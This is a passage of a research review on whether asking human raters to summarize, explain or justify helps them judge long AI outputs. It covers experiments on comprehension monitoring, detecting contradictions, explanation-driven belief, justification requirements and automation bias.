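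An employer who wants to test a summary step should therefore compare large groups of raters or have each rater judge many outputs. Five outputs are too few to show reliably whether one rater knows what they have understood.

Experiments can also lose many readers because they give every text the same rating. For the large 2017 experiment with seventh graders, Prinz and colleagues list comprehension scores for 480 students but gammas for only 349, and identical ratings are the most likely reason for much of that gap. Losing these readers can distort a comparison if a remedy changes how many are lost. In Pao's first experiment, seven students who reread and three who wrote keywords predicted the same score for every text, so the remaining groups were not quite the ones Pao had assigned at random.

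Pao found that keywords affected the average gap between judgments and scores but not gamma, and suggested that gamma might be the wrong measure for experiments like this. The two results don't necessarily conflict, but Pao's doubt about gamma is reasonable because each gamma is based on at most ten pairs of texts. Using more texts per reader would help more than replacing gamma, because any measure of ranking is unreliable with only five texts.

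### Judging a single text

All of the comparisons in the meta-analysis involved several separate texts, but a rater often has one long report and needs to know which parts of it they have understood. Egan's experiment is the closest to this situation. In it, delayed summaries did not bring students' judgments closer to their scores on either of two texts.

Egan asked students for separate judgments about details and explanations, and found that they used different cues for each. Before reading, some students also received either a diagram of the connections in the text or a list of facts from it. The study used two texts with a similar structure, but students found one more interesting, and their judgments, scores and accuracy all differed between the two. A method that works for one text might therefore work less well for a similar one.

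The experiment does not show whether delayed summaries would help a reader rank the sections of a report. The benefit may well be smaller than with separate texts, because sections of one report share a subject and much of their vocabulary. A reader summarizing the third section from memory may draw on the second without noticing, and conclude that they understood both.

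## Does a reader who judges their understanding well also find more errors?

A reader who judges their understanding well does not necessarily find more errors. Students in the earlier experiments judged their own understanding, whereas someone signing off on an output has to judge whether it is right. Understanding helps readers catch some errors, mainly contradictions within a text and claims that conflict with what they already know. But a reader can understand a false report perfectly, and explaining a claim often makes it more believable.

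### Understanding a false report

Readers can build a good situation model of a text whether or not the text is true. Suppose a town's wells are turning salty because the town pumps out so much groundwater that seawater seeps in, but an AI system blames road salt. In its clear, coherent account, crews salt the roads every winter, melting snow washes the salt into the ground, and the salt reaches the wells in spring. A rater could summarize this account from memory the next day and explain how each step leads to the next. They could also infer that the wells should recover after a winter without snow, even if the account doesn't mention it. A comprehension experiment would count that inference as correct, because researchers base the answer key on the text.

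A rater can therefore be in any of four situations:

| | The report is right | The report is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The rater understood it | Good summary, should approve | Good summary, should reject |
| The rater did not understand it | Poor summary, should reread | Poor summary, should reread |

Trying to write a summary can show the rater which row they are in, but not which column.

How much it helps to judge one's understanding accurately depends on how often understanding a report exposes its errors. For example, a rater might read 200 reports, 40 of them wrong, and understand half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. They approve a report if they think they understood it and they noticed no error. If they never notice errors, 20 percent of the reports they approve will be wrong, however accurately they judge their understanding.

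Now suppose they notice half the errors in reports they really understood and none in the others. If they know exactly which 100 reports they understood, they will approve 90, of which 10 (11 percent) are wrong. If they can only guess which 100 they understood, they will approve 95, of which 15 (16 percent) are wrong. Better monitoring helps here only because understanding a report exposes some of its errors.

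The example assumes that wrong reports are as easy to understand as right ones. Some wrong reports are harder because their reasoning is muddled. A rater who can't summarize such a report has reason to be suspicious, but would get no such warning from the report on road salt.

### Contradictions within a text

A reader who has understood a text should at least notice when it contradicts itself. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, tested this with 94 psychology students. Each student read three texts, two of which ended with a pair of contradictory sentences. In a text about politics, for instance, the second-to-last sentence stated that voters often changed their party and preferred candidate. The last sentence then explained "this stability in the opinions of the electorate."

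The conditions were very favorable for finding errors. The researchers told students to look for contradictions, showed them two in a practice text, and let them take as long as they liked with the text in front of them. Half of the students read one-paragraph texts, and the other half read the same paragraphs, each after two introductory ones. After each text, students rated their understanding from 1 to 4.

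Students found 79 percent of the contradictions in the one-paragraph texts and 51 percent in the three-paragraph texts. These are the percentages they found at each level of rated understanding:

| Rating of understanding | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 63 | 42 |
| 3 | 80 | 55 |
| 4 | 100 | 52 |

With all students pooled, a high rating was a good sign that the student had found the contradiction in the short texts (gamma = .61). In the three-paragraph texts, which are still far shorter than a typical AI report, ratings barely predicted detection (gamma = .09). Students missed 46 contradictions in these longer texts, and in 35 of those cases they rated their understanding 3 or 4.

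These gammas mix differences between students with differences between texts, unlike those in most later experiments. Finding a contradiction could also have changed a student's rating, since a text that contradicts itself is in one sense impossible to understand. But neither problem makes it less worrying that students so often felt confident after missing an error they had been told to look for.

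Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they are following a text until something goes wrong, such as meeting an unfamiliar term, so a contradiction they miss doesn't disturb that assumption. Whether students noticed a contradiction also depended on its wording. When readers meet a phrase like "this stability," they look back for the stability it refers to and find the opposite. When the last sentence instead ended with "thus stabilizing political opinions," the stability was presented as new information, and students had less reason to compare it with the earlier text. In the longer texts, students missed the contradiction while feeling confident in 51 percent of cases when it was worded as new information, and in 23 percent when it was worded as a reference to something already mentioned.

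A delayed summary might not help readers find contradictions. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992), José Otero and Walter Kintsch tested what readers remembered of short paragraphs that contained contradictory statements. Readers who had missed the contradiction often recalled only one statement or neither, and others explained the contradiction away. Someone who has forgotten half of a contradiction can still write a smooth summary, so the forgetting that makes a delayed summary a good test of understanding could also hide the error. Explaining each paragraph with the text still visible seems better suited to finding contradictions, because the reader has to connect that paragraph with earlier ones.

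### Comparing a text with what one knows

Most wrong reports don't contradict themselves, so a rater also has to check their claims against other knowledge. Readers do some of this automatically. In *Getting a picture that is both accurate and stable*, Schroeder, Richter and Hoever describe an experiment in which people saw words one at a time and judged only whether each was spelled correctly. Participants were slower and made more mistakes when a correctly spelled word completed a false statement, such as "Soft soap is edible." They evidently noticed that the statement was false, although the task didn't require it.

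This works well for soap because everyone knows about it. Schroeder and colleagues tested less obvious errors with 70 psychology students, who read two texts of about 4,000 words, one on smoking and one on attraction between people. The researchers had put a faulty argument into 30 sentences of each text. One sentence cited a fall in the share of teenagers who smoke, from 80 to 50 percent, as evidence of growing interest in smoking. Another reversed cause and effect, so that a father showed how much he enjoyed his cigarette after dinner because his children liked smoking.

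The students read for understanding, without any warning about errors. They then saw statements based on the texts and judged whether each one matched the text and whether it was convincing. They found 87 percent of the paraphrases of sound sentences convincing, but also 54 percent of the paraphrases of faulty ones. They found a faulty paraphrase convincing 70 percent of the time when they thought it matched the text, and 14 percent of the time when they thought it didn't.

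Schroeder and colleagues conclude that comprehension and checking influence each other. Readers are less likely to build an implausible claim into their situation model, but once a claim is part of the model, they tend to accept it and use it to judge whatever comes next. Some of the gap between 70 and 14 percent may only reflect students' wish to answer consecutive questions consistently. The researchers corrected for this, using answers to statements that came from neither text, and still found the same general pattern. However, they did not control which claims entered a student's situation model, so the evidence that accepting a claim makes it more convincing is weaker than it could have been if they had.

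A rater whose situation model comes entirely from one report can only check whether that report is internally consistent. A hydrologist reading about road salt might wonder why the wells nearest the sea are the saltiest. Someone who knows nothing about groundwater can only compare each claim with the previous ones, and would find no contradiction. Writing a better summary or a more thorough explanation would not supply the missing knowledge.

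### Explaining a claim can make it more believable

*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) tested whether people keep believing a claim after learning that the evidence for it was invented. In the second experiment, 60 Stanford students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Half read that the successful firefighter preferred risky choices and the unsuccessful one preferred cautious choices, and the other half read the reverse. Some students then wrote an explanation of the relationship between risk preference and success. The researchers told most of the students, including everyone who had written an explanation, that both cases were fictitious.

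All students then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in five new situations. If the students had discarded the fake evidence, the two versions of the story would have led to the same estimates. These are the actual differences:

| Group | Gap between the two versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Not told that the cases were fictitious | 81 |
| Told, without having written an explanation | 36 |
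| Told, after having written an explanation | 68 |

Students who had explained the relationship kept most of their belief in it. Explaining reliably affected a combined score from three measures, but not every measure separately. Anderson and colleagues argue that an explanation becomes independent of the evidence that prompted it. A student who has imagined a brave firefighter rushing into a burning building still finds the story plausible after learning that the firefighter never existed. Another student can just as easily imagine a careful firefighter who weighs the risks first.

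In the first experiment, every student was asked to explain the relationship, but some misunderstood and restated what the two cases showed. These students held on to their belief less than those who gave a general cause. However, the students chose these approaches themselves, and the difference was not reliable in the second experiment, so the result only weakly suggests that people hold on to a claim less after restating it than after explaining it.

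Derek Koehler reviewed many such studies in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He proposed that explaining a claim makes people more confident in it because they temporarily assume it is true and see how well it accounts for the evidence. Any task that requires this assumption should have the same effect. This is a problem for using self-explanation to check AI outputs, because a rater who asks how each paragraph supports the report's conclusion is treating the conclusion as true.

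Explaining can also lead people to overlook cases that don't fit. In 2013, Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder had people learn to sort examples into categories. When an obvious pattern had exceptions, people who explained why examples belonged to their categories learned less well than those who didn't, apparently because they relied too heavily on the pattern. A rater who has explained the road-salt theory might dismiss a salty well that lies far from any road.

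### Recalling compared with explaining

The experiments on delayed summaries and self-explanation did not measure how many errors readers found. A study of analogies is closer to the comparison an employer would need, because its participants either wrote down what they remembered or gave reasons before judging quality.

Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, asked students to rate how sound the match was between pairs of short stories, on a scale from 1 to 5. In one story, a hawk gives a hunter feathers for his arrows, and the hunter promises never to shoot at hawks again. A story about a country that sells computers to a hostile neighbor is a good match, because the neighbor also gives up its attacks. A poor match is a story in which an eagle gives a sportsman feathers and he later shoots the eagle, even though the characters are similar.

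Before rating each pair, some students spent three minutes writing their reasons, some wrote down what they remembered of the first story, and others did a crossword puzzle. In the second experiment, which had 128 students, another group rated the pairs immediately. These were the average ratings:

| Task before rating | Good match, different characters | Poor match, similar characters | Difference |
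|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Crossword | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Writing down what they remembered | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Writing reasons | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

Students who wrote reasons rated the poor matches higher and were worse at telling them from good ones. This may be because they listed almost eight similarities for every difference. Superficial similarities are also easier to put into words than a shared plot. Students who wrote down what they remembered also tended to give higher ratings than the control groups, but they told good matches from poor ones about as well as those groups did.

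The harm to students' ability to distinguish the pairs was barely statistically significant, and in the first experiment, with 72 students, it was too small to rule out chance. Judging whether two stories match also differs a lot from checking a report, and the students wrote down what they remembered right after reading, not after a long delay. Still, the study is a reason not to treat summaries and explanations as interchangeable. A rater who writes "the report is right because..." may look mainly for reasons to approve it.

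### When explaining lowers confidence

Explaining can also lower people's confidence in their understanding. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, then to write a step-by-step explanation of how the devices work. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. They found it in several groups of students, and ratings dropped much less for other kinds of knowledge, such as facts and film plots.

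Philip Fernbach and colleagues extended the finding to politics in 2013. People who tried to explain how a policy would work became less sure they understood it, and their opinions became less extreme. Listing reasons for their opinion did not make them more moderate. But in 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported three replication attempts, and explaining the policies did not make people more moderate in any of them. People may therefore discover that they understand something poorly without changing their opinion of it.

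These findings are compatible with the firefighter experiment because Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood a device, while Anderson and colleagues asked what people believed about firefighters. Trying to explain something could make a person less sure that they understand it, or more sure that it is true, depending partly on how well the attempt goes. Most people get stuck when they try to explain how a flush toilet works, but almost anyone can invent a reason why bold or careful people make good firefighters.

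A rater explaining an AI report may be closer to the second case. Someone explaining a zipper has to come up with the mechanism, whereas the rater has just read one. If the report on the wells describes each step from road to well, the rater can fluently explain a process that isn't happening. A harder test would be to ask them to explain a step the report leaves out, such as how the salt gets through a layer of clay.

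### Reasons written by an AI model

Raters often receive a model's output together with its reasons for that output. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, studied how such reasons affect people's judgments. They took 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, with the right answer and one wrong answer to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was their bedroom. GPT-4o argued for this answer by citing quiet and privacy, and against it by noting that some people share a bedroom.

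People recruited online rated how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with earlier ratings of the same answers without any arguments. Averaged over the two sets of questions, the results were:

| Argument shown | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
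| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Arguments for an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible but, surprisingly, made right answers seem less so. Palta and colleagues suggest that people grow suspicious when someone argues for the obvious. Arguments against an answer lowered the ratings of right answers even further, by more than a full point. In every case, the arguments brought the ratings of right and wrong answers closer together.

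If raters responded to reports in the same way, they would approve more wrong reports after seeing the model's reasons. After seeing objections, they would reject more wrong reports, but also many right ones. Unlike most reports, the questions had answers that people could judge from common sense, and the arguments added no evidence. A good reason that cites a source could help more, because the rater can check the source.

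### Comparing an output with other sources

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, observed 20 people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The participants all used such agents at least once a week. They had to decide whether the agent had correctly completed tasks such as screening job applicants and sorting customer reviews. The researchers chose tasks that contained an error, made either by the agent or by the person who wrote its instructions.

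In half of the 46 sessions, participants could also see a diagram of the agent's steps and open each step to inspect it. This improved both their understanding and their verdicts. Participants with the diagram answered 82 percent of questions about the agent's process correctly, compared with 57 percent without it, and their verdicts were right in 65 percent of sessions instead of 30 percent. The diagram improved understanding and gave participants more to check at the same time, so the study can't show how much understanding alone contributed. What participants did with the available information also mattered:

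| How participants checked | Sessions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No observable checking | 3 | 0 |
| Looked only at the output | 10 | 1 |
| Looked only at the diagram | 2 | 0 |
| Looked at both but did not compare sources | 8 | 4 |
| Compared sources with each other | 23 | 17 |

Comparing sources included reading the instructions alongside the output or rerunning a step to see whether it gave the same result. Participants who looked only at the output often checked whether it was complete but not whether it was correct. One approved the applicant screening because there were three applications and the final spreadsheet had three entries.

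Comparing sources helped even without the diagram, leading to a correct verdict in 6 of 10 sessions. But participants chose how to check, so those who compared sources may already have been more careful or more skilled. Every task also contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The study therefore can't show whether comparing sources would lead people to reject more correct work.

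The diagram's benefit depended on the error. When an agent had sent two groups of news articles to the wrong places, the diagram showed the mix-up directly, and the share of correct verdicts rose from one in six to five in six. In the applicant screening, the agent had accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe. The agent's steps looked normal, so understanding them helped little. Participants had to doubt the place name itself, and only three of the six with the diagram reached the right verdict.

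## What happens when people must explain or justify before accepting AI output?

Having to give reasons can make people better at choosing which AI outputs to accept. In a 2026 experiment, students who had to justify each decision accepted far fewer flawed writing suggestions from an AI model, and about as many sound ones. In another experiment, novice programmers who had to explain AI-written code before using it were half as likely to fail to repair it later. That experiment did not test whether they would have rejected bad code. Neither experiment used anything like a thirty-page report.

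### Better judgment or greater strictness?

A rater who rejects every output catches every error, so researchers testing whether requiring a justification helps also need to measure how often people reject correct outputs.

Suppose that 20 of 100 outputs are flawed, and a rater rejects 8 of the flawed outputs (40 percent) and 8 of the 80 sound ones (10 percent). The employer then asks the rater to explain each output before scoring it, and in the next 100 the rater rejects 13 flawed outputs (65 percent). Whether the rater's judgment has improved depends on how many sound outputs they now reject. If they still reject 8, they have become better at telling sound outputs from flawed ones, but if they reject 20 (25 percent), they have only become stricter.

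*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of appropriate reliance on AI that requires people to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. One way to measure the ability to distinguish them is d′ ("d-prime"), a statistic from signal detection theory. Suppose every output raises some doubt in the rater. Flawed outputs raise more doubt on average, but some sound outputs raise more than some flawed ones. The rater rejects any output that raises more doubt than a threshold. d′ is the distance between the average doubt about flawed outputs and the average doubt about sound ones, measured in standard deviations. A rater with a d′ of zero can't tell them apart. The rater's strictness depends on where they set the threshold.

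Let H be the share of flawed outputs that the rater rejects, and FA the share of sound ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A rater who rejects 40 percent of flawed outputs has a threshold 0.25 standard deviations above the average doubt for flawed outputs. Because they reject 10 percent of sound outputs, the same threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average for sound ones. The two averages are therefore 1.03 apart. The other quantity, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the averages up to the threshold, so a lower c means a stricter rater. These are the results for the three cases:

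| Rater | Flawed outputs rejected (of 20) | Sound outputs rejected (of 80) | d′ | c | Right decisions (of 100) | Flawed share of approved outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation step | 8 | 8 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 80 | 14% |
| Stricter | 13 | 20 | 1.06 | 0.14 | 73 | 10% |
| Better at telling them apart | 13 | 8 | 1.67 | 0.45 | 85 | 9% |

An employer who looked only at the approved outputs would see almost the same improvement in both cases. But the stricter rater makes fewer right decisions than before, because they send back 12 more sound outputs to catch 5 more flawed ones. (In the last row, c falls although the rater rejects no more sound outputs. Flawed outputs now raise more doubt, so the midpoint has moved up toward the threshold.)

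Greater strictness can still be worthwhile. If the outputs are drug doses, catching 5 more errors easily justifies rechecking 12 correct doses. Leniency can also help. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares taking an AI system's advice with having a second person settle disagreements between a human and the AI. In its model, when the AI is more accurate than the people, those who readily accept its advice can do better than the second procedure, even if they are poor at spotting the AI's errors. In the example above, a rater who approved all 100 outputs without reading them would make 80 right decisions, as many as the rater made before the explanation step, so the number of right decisions is a poor measure of how well someone checks.

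d′ needs a lot of data. Estimated from 100 outputs, 20 of them flawed, it has a margin of error of about 0.7 in either direction. A rise from 1.03 to 1.67 in one rater could easily be chance, so a trial needs many raters or many outputs.

### Justifying decisions about writing suggestions

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested something close to requiring a justification before sign-off. Students in a data science course had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using educational data to settle a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1 then suggested eight improvements to each student's draft, and the students chose which ones the model should carry out.

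Four of the suggestions were sound and four were deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion offered an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. A second recommended irrelevant data, a third drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and a fourth advised putting the hypothesis after a long background section, which doesn't suit a short proposal. All students saw a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes.

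The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion and write a brief justification for each decision. Another 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion without writing justifications. The remaining 66, the batch group, could accept everything, reject everything or accept some suggestions, much as in a commercial writing tool. Because of a configuration error, students in the batch group who chose "some" could select only one suggestion, so the group's results show only how many students accepted everything. Five students dropped out, one from the justification group and four from the batch group.

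These are the average acceptance rates in the two main groups, with d′ calculated from them:

| Group | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | 81% | 65% | 0.49 |
| Decisions with justifications | 86% | 41% | 1.31 |

Justification clearly improved students' choices rather than just making them stricter, which would have lowered their acceptance of sound suggestions too. Its effects on flawed and sound suggestions differed significantly (p < .001), and acceptance fell reliably for each of the four flawed suggestions. Acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, but the data are also compatible with no change or a small fall. The d′ values are rough because they come from group averages, but the difference between them is large.

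One of the researchers reviewed 152 suggestions and found five that did not fit the design, all of which were meant to be sound. Students may therefore have been right to reject a few suggestions that the analysis counted as sound.

Deciding on each suggestion separately did not help by itself. In the batch group, 32 percent of students accepted every suggestion, compared with 31 percent of those who had to decide on each one separately. Among students who also had to justify their decisions, 16 percent accepted every suggestion, although the difference from the decisions-only group was not quite statistically significant (p = .068).

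It is less clear why justification worked. Among students who did not accept everything, those who had to justify their choices typically spent about five minutes deciding, compared with two minutes for those who did not. The extra time alone might have helped. Being asked for reasons could also have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues consider suspicion alone an unlikely explanation because students did not become more suspicious of sound suggestions. But a student who suspects that some suggestions are bad may read everything more closely, which would also improve their choices. The researchers propose a comparison with students who spend as long writing something that involves no evaluation. The result would matter to an employer because a minimum reading time would be easier to introduce than written reasons.

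Many of the justifications were shallow. Students who accepted flawed suggestions most often gave vague approval, such as "worth adding," and some repeated the benefits stated in the model's output. Others relied on a general rule, for example that more evidence is always better. A common reason for rejecting a suggestion was that it was unnecessary. Some students gave the same few words for every flawed suggestion.

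Students also rejected bad suggestions for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Twenty-four students objected that the invented theory contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 students who rejected this suggestion mentioned that the theory might be false. Some of them had tried to look up the theory or the journal, and others relied on what they already knew about learning. A student who rejects an invented theory because it weakens their argument might well accept one that strengthens it. Similarly, a rater could pass a fictitious source because it fits a report's conclusion. The improvement in d′ doesn't show that justification would prevent this.

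Explaining a claim can make it more believable, but students who had to justify their decisions did not find flawed suggestions more attractive. This may be because they had to justify rejecting suggestions as well as accepting them, so the task did not lead them to assume a suggestion was right.

Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than current models would normally produce. If only 20 in 100 had been flawed and students had accepted each kind at the same rate as in the study, flawed suggestions would have made up about 17 percent of those accepted when students didn't have to justify their decisions and 11 percent when they did. But people may check less carefully when errors are rare, and Tao and colleagues warn against treating their acceptance rates as typical. The students were also judging short suggestions about drafts they had just written, so they had little trouble understanding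 them. Someone rating a long report may not understand it well enough to judge it.

### Explaining code before using it

Programmers often accept AI-generated code that they couldn't have written themselves. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested what happens when they must explain the code before accepting it. The 78 participants were novices who knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build a web application for course sign-ups.

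One group of 26 participants worked without AI. Another 26 could use Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely and add its code to their program with a click. For the last 26, the software blocked code from the same model until they had explained how the code worked, and a second model, GPT-4o, graded their explanations. To pass, an explanation had to describe causes and effects, so saying that a button adds a course to a list was not enough. After a failed explanation, the participant received two or three guiding questions from GPT-4o and tried again. Participants needed an average of 2.4 attempts to pass each check, and 62 percent of the failed attempts only repeated the request to the AI or the names in the code.

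After the 90 minutes, everyone lost access to AI and received a version of their program with a new bug. The code no longer waited for the database to confirm an enrollment before showing it on the screen, so a course could appear in a student's schedule and vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the bug.

| Group | Average score for the application | Average building time (minutes) | Failed to fix the bug |
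|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 88 | 8 of 26 |
| Unrestricted AI | 92% | 48 | 20 of 26 |
| AI with required explanations | 89% | 65 | 10 of 26 |

The AI groups built applications of about the same quality, but twice as many people failed the repair among those who did not have to explain the code. Because the groups were small, the true gap in failure rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 63 percentage points.

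The experiment measured participants' later performance, whereas a sign-off depends on what they accept at the time. Participants had to give a passing explanation of how the code worked before they could use it, but the software didn't ask them whether the code was correct. Their finished applications were no better than those of the unrestricted group, so there is no sign that explaining helped them reject bad code. However, the model's code mostly worked, so there were few errors to catch.

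Another problem is that explaining the code several times gave participants practice for the repair task. The software always prompted them to explain how the code handled "state updates," which means how the program keeps track of changes such as a new enrollment, and the bug was in that part of the program. One of Sankaranarayanan's examples of a passing explanation even describes how waiting for the database keeps the screen and the stored data in agreement. The software might have helped much less with a bug elsewhere, such as in the search function.

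The guiding questions may have helped too. A participant who failed to explain a piece of code received hints about what they had missed, like those a tutor would give. Neither a delayed summary nor a silent self-explanation provides such hints. Sankaranarayanan also acknowledges that the interruption itself may have contributed. To separate these effects, an experiment would need one group that explains without feedback and another that sees the questions but doesn't have to answer them.

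Building the application took about 16 minutes longer when participants had to explain, a third more time than with unrestricted AI. Of the participants who had to explain, 72 percent initially found the requirement annoying or an obstacle. But 64 percent of those who fixed the bug said the requirement was the only reason they knew where to look.

Some programmers ask for explanations without being required to. In the unrestricted group, the six people who fixed the bug had asked the AI an average of 4.2 questions about how its code worked, compared with 0.4 among those who failed. Those who fixed it may just have been more careful or more capable. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) analyzed the diaries of 207 software engineering students. One student described rewriting AI code until they understood it, and only then using it. Another struggled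 to understand even simple syntax when they later wanted to change their program.

Working code doesn't prove that the person who submitted it understands it. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar program, first without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and then with it. The students performed better with Copilot but understood the program no better. Because everyone worked without Copilot first, practice may explain some of the improvement, but practice should also have helped their understanding.

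### Quoting evidence for a judgment

Companies and researchers paid people to label data, such as whether a web page was relevant to a search, long before people checked the work of chatbots. A simple way to make these annotators give reasons is to have them copy the passage that supports their judgment. Researchers call this passage a rationale.

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, tested a justification requirement on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers rated the relevance of 700 web pages, with five workers per page in each version of the task. In one version they gave only a rating, and in another they also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported it. The researchers compared the ratings with existing expert judgments, which classed 54 percent of the pages as relevant.

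Individual workers agreed with the experts 65 percent of the time without a rationale and 80 percent with one. When the researchers combined five workers' ratings, agreement rose from 86 to 92 percent. The researchers ignored the excerpts in these comparisons, so the benefit did not depend on anyone reading them.

McDonnell and colleagues did not report the two kinds of mistake separately, so d′ cannot be calculated. Still, a change in strictness is unlikely to explain a 15-point gain when relevant and irrelevant pages were almost equally common. For strictness to explain it, workers without rationales would have had to favor one answer heavily, for example by calling nearly all the relevant pages and about three-quarters of the irrelevant ones relevant.

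A more serious concern is that the rationale version may have attracted more careful workers. People on Mechanical Turk choose their own tasks, and someone hoping to click through quickly would probably avoid one that requires an excerpt. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that rationales discourage cheating because finding a plausible excerpt for a random answer takes about as much effort as making an honest judgment. That would help an employer with careless raters, but careful raters might benefit much less.

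Giving a rationale took little extra time. Workers who had done at least 20 tasks eventually took about 29 seconds per task with a rationale and 27 without. They were probably already looking for a passage to base their judgment on, so they only had to copy it. A rationale for a thirty-page report would take longer, because no single passage shows that its conclusion is right.

Rationales also help people who review someone else's rating. In another version of the task, reviewers saw a worker's rating and excerpt and had to say whether they agreed and why. Agreement with the experts reached 85 percent with one reviewer and 96 percent with four. By comparison, five people who each gave their own rating and excerpt reached 92 percent. The reviewers' own written reasons may have contributed to this improvement.

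Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues later collected about 25,000 judgments for *Crowd vs. Expert* (2018) and used rationales to study why annotators disagree. Unlike a rating alone, an excerpt given as a rationale can show whether two people relied on different passages or read the same one differently.

Copying a passage is a much smaller task than explaining a report, but an annotator can write a fluent explanation without consulting the evidence. Copying sends them back to the source, where they may notice that it doesn't support their judgment.

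### Expecting to answer for a decision

A rater might check more carefully just because they expect to have to defend their decision. Psychologists call this expectation accountability and have studied it for decades among people who work with automated systems such as autopilots.

People who rely on automated systems make two typical mistakes. They overlook a problem because the system didn't report it (an omission error), or they follow the system's wrong instruction despite having better information (a commission error). Approving a flawed AI output when evidence against it is available resembles a commission error.

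*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how common both mistakes were in a simulated flying task with 80 students. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and other instruments never were. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of them, while those without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.9 of these, and almost a quarter followed all six.

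Yet students with the aid handled more of the 100 events correctly (89, compared with 84), because the aid was usually right. As with d′, the difficulty is that a system can improve overall results while its users miss most of its mistakes.

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit in a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with the help of a decision aid. Students made more errors when the aid was right 60 percent of the time than when it was right 80 percent of the time, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

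Expecting to explain a text did not by itself make Fukaya's readers better at judging how well they understood it. Accountability may still have a modest role in sign-offs, because a rater who expects to defend an approval may compare a report's figures with its sources and catch an error.

Accountability can also affect behavior other than checking. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins asked 40 people to manage resources with an AI agent and told half of them to expect to justify their strategy. As the title indicates, those people shared more with the agent. Greater sharing does not imply that they caught more of an AI system's mistakes.

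Unlike with the students, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a flight simulation by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reported in *Automation Bias*. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automated systems more often, whichever group they were in. But conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more, so this doesn't show that feeling responsible makes pilots check more. Pilots are already responsible for the safety of every flight, so an experimenter's request may have added little. Raters who score outputs anonymously for a few cents each have less to answer for, so requiring them to defend their decisions might change their work more.

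## How could a summary or explanation step be built into the rating of long AI outputs?

An employer could have raters read several outputs, summarize each from memory after reading them all, and check whatever they couldn't reconstruct before scoring. Most of these steps have some basis in the experiments on readers, but the students in those experiments never had to decide whether a text was right. For six outputs of about eight pages each, the extra steps would add roughly an hour to 72 minutes of ordinary rating. That hour could instead be used for source checks or most of a second rater's review.

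### Two precedents from OpenAI

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using labelers' judgments of which of two summaries was better. Before seeing the post, the labelers wrote a "naive interpretation" of each summary. The researchers found that this exposed ambiguities the labelers might have missed if they had read the post first.

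According to one summary in the paper, nothing has worked on the post writer's fleas, and Comfortis, a flea drug, is not a long-term solution. Someone who hasn't seen the post would probably conclude that the drug had failed. In fact it was the only treatment that had worked, and the writer was worried about side effects. A labeler who already knew this could easily read the right meaning into the summary.

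This precedent has little to do with delayed summaries. The labelers interpreted a sentence or two, with no delay, to check whether the text was clear. The paper also doesn't compare their judgments with those of labelers who skipped the step.

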